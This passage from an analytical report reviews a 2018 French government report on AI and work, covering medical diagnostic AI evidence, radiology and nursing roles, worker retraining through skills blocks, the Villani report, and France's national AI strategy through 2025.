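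French medicine had been slow to adopt technology much simpler than AI. Telemedicine accounted for 0.3% of consultations in 2015, and fewer than 1% of the population had a shared electronic medical record in 2016, twelve years after its launch. The state and the public health insurer paid for 80% of health spending and set the prices, so a new service needed their approval to earn much money. Strict rules on health data also made it harder to train software. The rapporteurs thought device makers or supplementary health insurers could still disrupt the sector, for example by offering online consultations run by software, if patients wanted them and professionals trusted them.

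### What the cancer figures measured

To show how good diagnostic software had become, the rapporteurs wrote that AI had detected breast cancer with a success rate of 92%, against 96% for specialists and 99.5% for the two combined. The figures come from *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), but they are not success rates. The team had entered a competition to detect metastases (cancer that has spread) in images of lymph nodes, not cancer in the breast. Their program learned from 270 slides and then gave each of 130 test slides a probability of containing metastases.

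The competition's organisers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve shows how many cancerous slides a reader catches, and how many normal ones the reader wrongly flags, at each possible threshold for raising the alarm. If *S*₊ is the score of a randomly chosen cancerous slide and *S*₋ that of a randomly chosen normal one, then:

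AUC = P(*S*₊ > *S*₋) + ½ P(*S*₊ = *S*₋)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The program's AUC was 0.925, the pathologist's was 0.966, and the two combined reached 0.995. But a program with an AUC of 1 could still miss every cancer. This would happen if it scored every cancerous slide 0.4 and every normal slide 0.3, and the laboratory flagged only slides scoring above 0.5.

*Identifying Metastases in Sentinel Lymph Nodes with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Jing and Jackson, 2016) reported an AUC of 0.90 for another system that addressed the same challenge. The system caught 96% of cancerous slides and cleared 89% of normal ones. If 100 of 1,000 slides contained metastases, a system with those rates would catch 96 and raise 99 false alarms, so about half its alarms would be wrong.

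Wang and colleagues made the confusion more likely by calling the difference between the AUC and 1 an "error rate". They also compared their program with only one pathologist. Their more useful finding was that the program and the pathologist tended to make different mistakes, which explains why combining them helped so much.

The rapporteurs misdescribed these results, but they also understated how good the software had become. When the organisers published the competition's results in the medical journal JAMA in December 2017, the best program had reached 0.994, while eleven pathologists working under time pressure averaged 0.810.

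### From tests to clinics

Watson did not live up to its reputation. IBM had trained Watson's cancer software with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, using a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. In July 2018 the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations by the software. In 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment company Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The rapporteurs had warned that doctors would not use tools without proof that the tools worked.

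Better evidence now exists for breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which covered about 106,000 women, two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the other group, AI software first rated each mammogram's risk, and normally only the high-risk ones went to two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and had 29% more cancers detected. Gommers and colleagues followed the women for two years and reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76.

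If screening takes up a tenth of a radiologist's week, a 44% cut in readings saves only 4.4% of the week. A hospital group would need about 23 radiologists for the saving to equal one full-time post.

AI can now diagnose far more than single diseases in images. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. These are actual success rates, and well above what the rapporteurs expected. But the study tested only one part of a doctor's job, and someone still has to examine a real patient, agree on a treatment and take responsibility for it.

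### How health jobs have changed

Demand for radiologists has grown even as the software has improved. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, according to Deena Mousa's *The algorithm will see you now* (2025). Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated a shortage of 29% in 2024. These countries pay and train doctors differently from France, but their experience suggests that better image-reading software does not necessarily reduce demand for radiologists.

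In France, companies sell AI mainly as an aid to professionals. The Paris company Gleamer makes software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays. In a 2022 study in *Radiology*, Guermazi and colleagues reported that 24 readers, including emergency and family doctors, caught 75% of fractures with the software and 65% without it. This supports the forecast that doctors outside radiology could read more images themselves. Doctolib, a medical booking platform, launched an assistant in 2024 that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The rapporteurs did not discuss this use, which became much more practical with large language models.

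The report's ECG forecast has held up well technically. A study by Johnson and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, compared software with technicians on recordings from 14,606 patients. The software missed a critical rhythm disorder in 0.3% of patients, compared with 4.4% for the technicians, but raised more false alarms. Such software threatens the technicians' analysis more directly than the cardiologist's decisions about treatment. In laboratories, machines already do much of the routine analysis, but French law still makes a medical biologist, who is a doctor or pharmacist, responsible for the results.

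Telemedicine grew quickly, but AI had little to do with it. The public health insurer began to reimburse video consultations in September 2018, and the pandemic then gave patients and doctors a strong reason to use them. Video consultations made up roughly 4% of general practitioners' consultations in 2021.

France has also given nurses more responsibility, mainly because it is short of doctors. A decree of July 2018 created advanced practice nurses, who can follow patients with certain chronic diseases. A 2023 law let patients see them without a referral in some settings, and a 2025 law widened the role of nurses in general, including their right to prescribe. Radiographers have gained less, because interpreting images remains a doctor's task. In Britain, specially trained radiographers have written reports on X-rays since the 1990s, long before deep learning. The limited role of French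 radiographers is therefore due more to law and training than to a lack of software.

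## Recommendations and the national AI strategy

Benhamou and Janin delivered their advice on 29 March 2018, the day Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy. The strategy, which followed the Villani report, mostly concerned research. Benhamou and Janin's ideas on training and work organisation reached public policy slowly, often by routes that had little to do with their report.

### Two ways to use the same tool

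In some warehouses, a synthetic voice gave workers their instructions, and the same system monitored them. Benhamou and Janin used this example to show how software can break a job into fragments and leave the worker to carry out orders. They expected this to become more common once AI could supervise tasks.

An employer could instead use similar software to show warehouse workers the next hour's orders with a suggested route, and let them change the route or report a badly placed shelf. The rapporteurs argued that employers would benefit too, because an AI system works well only if its users can report its mistakes. Banks had found that tools meant to assist staff could be counterproductive when the answers were unsuitable.

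For this reason the rapporteurs favoured learning organisations, which are workplaces built around continuous learning, autonomy and shared problem-solving. As software takes over rule-based tasks, employers need more people who can communicate, influence decisions, pass on know-how and deal with the unexpected. Learning organisations develop these skills in everyday work.

The 2018 report gives this argument only two paragraphs. Benhamou's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, published in the *Revue d'économie industrielle* in 2020, makes a fuller case. A hierarchical company has already standardised its tasks and taught staff to follow rules, so it can easily replace them with software. AI also learns from past data, which may make a company's decisions more conservative unless its employees are willing to take risks. Training alone may not help, because a company that competes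 by cutting costs has little interest in teaching low-skilled staff to work with AI.

The article offers limited evidence for its argument. Many of its sector examples come from the hearings for the 2018 report and illustrate possible choices more than measured results. On learning organisations, Benhamou relied on research conducted with the economist Edward Lorenz, which used European surveys of working conditions. Surveys can show where such workplaces are common, but learning organisations may also employ better-educated people or do work that is harder to automate. A proper test would compare similar companies that introduced the same AI tool under different forms of organisation. By December 2020, Benhamou, still an economist at France Stratégie, nevertheless called the wide spread of learning organisations "essential" to limiting the replacement of workers.

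The report also said that companies would have to adapt to AI through social dialogue, the French term for consultation and negotiation between employers and workers' representatives. Yet none of its recommendations would have given workers or unions a new right to be heard. French law already required employers with at least 50 staff to consult the works council before introducing new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre applied this rule when it ordered a company to suspend AI tools that it had begun to introduce before the consultation was over.

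### Foresight and training

Benhamou and Janin made three recommendations, on foresight, training and safer career changes. For foresight, they wanted each industry to study which tasks AI could take over, how likely it was to make mistakes and how much the tasks depended on one another. The Réseau Emplois Compétences, a network of bodies that study jobs and skills, would collect the results and share the methods. France Stratégie ran this network, so it could carry out this recommendation itself. Sharing this work would matter most for administrative and finance staff, who work in every industry.

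It was less clear that companies would use the studies. Fewer than 15% of French companies said they managed skills, for example by comparing the skills they needed with those their staff had. The rapporteurs wanted the local human resources services for very small companies to help these companies identify tasks that could be automated and to warn them about work intensification. But these services did not exist everywhere and mainly offered basic advice on recruitment and employment law.

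The rapporteurs considered training for the few people who build AI separately from training for the many who use it. About 5,000 people worked in AI research in France. The rapporteurs also wanted to open computing jobs in general to school dropouts and people changing careers, citing Simplon, a school that offers free courses.

For everyone else, vocational and university courses would teach the AI tools of each trade. The rapporteurs said workers should be able to question a system's recommendation before acting on it, which required software that let users trace its whole decision process. They also admitted that some of the technology was hard to explain. A deep neural network, for example, does not produce a readable chain of reasons, so their condition was often impossible to meet.

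A worker can check an AI system's output if they have time to look at the evidence and some knowledge of where the system tends to go wrong. A bank adviser whose manager counts calls per hour has little chance to do this, however good their training. The report's advice on training therefore depends on its advice on work organisation.

The rapporteurs also suggested that organisations develop their own decision tools, and praised a biomedical research platform made by Bio-Modeling Systems. They cited no independent test of the platform, and the company's chief executive, Manuel Gea, was among the people they heard and thanked.

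### Could skills blocks retrain the drivers?

Benhamou and Janin acknowledged that they had no new recommendation on career changes. They supported existing efforts to protect people rather than jobs, especially skills blocks, which are parts of a diploma or vocational qualification that a worker can earn separately. A lorry driver who wanted to supervise automated fleets could take only the missing block instead of a whole course. They expected blocks to reduce costs and make course content quicker to update, though they said the second benefit still had to be verified. They also wanted to strengthen France's system for awarding qualifications for work experience.

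These tools suit the gradual scenario. The rapporteurs also considered a faster one, in which a safe, affordable automated lorry quickly won approval and public acceptance, and warned that it would cause "massive" retraining problems within a fairly short time. If 100,000 driving jobs disappeared and 3,000 of the drivers retired each year, for example, annual retirements would equal only 3% of the lost jobs.

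| | Jobs disappear over ten years | Jobs disappear over three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers who retire | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Drivers who need other work | 70,000 | 91,000 |
| Drivers who need other work, per year | 7,000 | About 30,300 |

The faster change more than quadruples the number of drivers who need new work each year. Even if skills blocks shortened every course by a third, training centres would need almost three times the capacity that full-length courses would require if the change were spread over ten years.

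Blocks save time only when the old and new occupations overlap. They help a driver become a fleet supervisor, but there will be few such posts, and a driver who wants to become a nurse has to learn almost everything. Blocks also do not provide an income during training or create vacancies near a driver's home. The report describes the danger clearly, but the response it proposes is too small.

Parliament extended the use of skills blocks with a law of 5 September 2018, which requires vocational qualifications in the national register to consist of them. The law also set up a scheme to fund long courses for people changing occupation, but it supports only about 20,000 workers a year across the whole economy. The drivers in the three-year example would exceed that number on their own.

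The rapporteurs had called for faster progress on blocks, but their report did not prompt the training reform. Blocks had existed since 2014, and Pénicaud presented the reform's outline on 5 March 2018, more than three weeks before she received the report.

### What Villani proposed on work

Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) gave work a chapter and proposed more new institutions than Benhamou and Janin did. Their main proposal was a permanent public laboratory on the transformation of work, run by the state, unions and local authorities. It would publish yearly studies of automation, organise public debate and test ways of helping people change occupation. They complained that forecasts started lively debates but hardly changed employment policy, so they wanted one body to do both the research and the experiments. The laboratory would also control part of a €15 billion skills plan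 that mainly served jobseekers and young people with few qualifications, and would spend that part on people who still had jobs.

Villani and colleagues also doubted that workers could manage the change alone. Under their plan, the free careers advice service would contact people in threatened occupations without waiting for them to ask. Long training leave would be reserved for people in listed at-risk occupations. Such leave would suit rapid disruption better than skills blocks, which help only people who already know what they want to learn. The September law instead abolished the old training leave and opened its replacement to employees generally.

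Targeting help at the workers most at risk works only if the list of exposed jobs is accurate. Villani and colleagues reproduced estimates by the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi (COE), another advisory body attached to the Prime Minister, in which cleaners held 21% of the jobs most exposed to automation. Office staff rank highest in the recent French count of exposure to generative AI, so a list drawn up in 2018 would probably have missed many of the people who now need help.

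On working conditions, Villani and colleagues went further than the rapporteurs. They wanted an index that would show whether a company's use of AI developed its workers' abilities, and they wanted to add new technology to the subjects that companies must negotiate with unions. They also proposed legislation on jobs in which a worker takes orders only from a machine or can speak to colleagues only through one.

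Villani and colleagues also asked who should pay for retraining. French employers contribute to vocational training in proportion to their wage bill, so a start-up with 500 employees could sell self-driving software to a carmaker with tens of thousands, take much of the profit and pay little towards retraining the carmaker's staff. They thought a tax on robots would discourage AI and be easy to avoid, and suggested trial negotiations among all the companies that contribute to a product. Benhamou and Janin made no equivalent proposal.

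### How the two reports influenced each other

There is good evidence that the two teams were in contact, but little that Villani borrowed from France Stratégie. Villani's foreword acknowledges France Stratégie's help in one short sentence, and the list of people heard includes de Margerie and Janin. Villani's proposals on jobs and working conditions rely heavily on the COE and do not mention France Stratégie.

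The Villani mission's influence on the report is easier to document than the reverse. Benhamou and Janin thanked the mission, called foresight one of its main themes and presented their plan for the Réseau Emplois Compétences as a complement to its work.

Both reports use warehouses as a warning and call for people and machines to complement each other. Shared sources may explain much of this similarity, because both teams used the COE's 2017 report and heard at least nine of the same people, including officials from the CGT and CFE-CGC unions and two specialists from the INRS, the national institute for workplace safety.

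The order of publication also does not always show who influenced whom. Villani and colleagues had already written that they took their plan for local laboratories from the work of the biologist François Taddei when, in April 2018, Taddei proposed laboratories where workers, apprentices, jobseekers and students could think about future occupations. AFP's *Impliquer actifs et étudiants pour imaginer les métiers de demain* (2018) described his idea as an echo of Villani's public laboratory.

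### What Macron announced

France Stratégie's report came too late to shape the strategy, except through earlier exchanges. Cassard's *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2019) describes a day of talks at the Collège de France. Villani opened it with Mahjoubi, one of the two ministers who had requested France Stratégie's report, and the first session covered research and training. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), a hearing record from parliament's science and technology office, notes that Macron closed the event by presenting the strategy.

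Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money over his term. Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* mentions a further €500 million of private funding and emphasises attracting the best researchers. Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy* lists research, the sharing of public data and rules that would let companies experiment. MESRI, the ministry of higher education and research, groups the measures under talent, the spread of AI through the economy and society, and ethics.

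Work is not a main heading in any of these accounts. Macron promised to double the number of students trained in AI, while Villani wanted to triple the number of people trained within three years. But training more specialists does little to help drivers or clerks whose jobs disappear. In November 2018 the government committed €665 million to AI research up to 2022. Attracting researchers was still a priority in September 2019, according to OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*.

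Macron's speech also drew most of the public response. The day after it, Syntec Numérique (2018) welcomed the strategy and said spreading AI throughout the economy had been one of its essential demands. There are few published reactions to France Stratégie's report itself. Union officials had spoken to the rapporteurs, but that does not mean they agreed with the conclusions. Benhamou's own 2020 article is the clearest example of academic work building on the report.

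### LaborIA and the later strategy

The government later took up some of Villani's ideas on work, including sector skills agreements (known by the French initials EDEC), through which the state helps an industry study and develop the skills it needs. Villani and colleagues had suggested them for companies and areas exposed to automation, while Benhamou and Janin do not mention them in their recommendations. LaborIA (2022) describes how a pilot agreement on AI led to a national one.

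The Labour Ministry and Inria, the national computing research institute, created LaborIA in November 2021 to study how people use AI at work and how this affects jobs, skills and social dialogue. It resembles the public laboratory that Villani had proposed more than three years earlier, but it concentrates on research and experiments and has no share of the skills plan's budget to spend.

LaborIA published a summary of its workplace studies in 2024. Managers often chose a system because they expected it to improve efficiency, but staff then found that it did not fit their actual work. The researchers advised employers to involve workers from the design stage. Their findings support the rapporteurs' view that the effects of AI depend on how employers introduce it, though the studies covered only a limited number of organisations that agreed to take part.

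Unions have since worked on the same problem. In early 2025 IRES, a research institute that serves the French unions, published practical tools for negotiating over AI. It had developed them with members of the CFDT, CGT, FO and CFE-CGC.

The second phase of the national strategy, announced in November 2021, still favoured specialists, with about €780 million for training students and researchers in AI. Official advice began to change in March 2024, when the government's AI commission recommended more training for people already in work and more social dialogue. In November 2025 the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, credited the strategy with progress in research but found that France had done too little to spread AI beyond specialists.

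Training for ordinary workers is now a larger part of government policy. The Osez l'IA ("Dare to use AI") plan, launched in July 2025, aims to train 15 million working people by 2030. The plan is much closer to what Benhamou and Janin recommended for ordinary users than anything Macron announced in 2018. But its target measures only how many people are trained, not whether they learn to question a system's answers or have time to do so at work.
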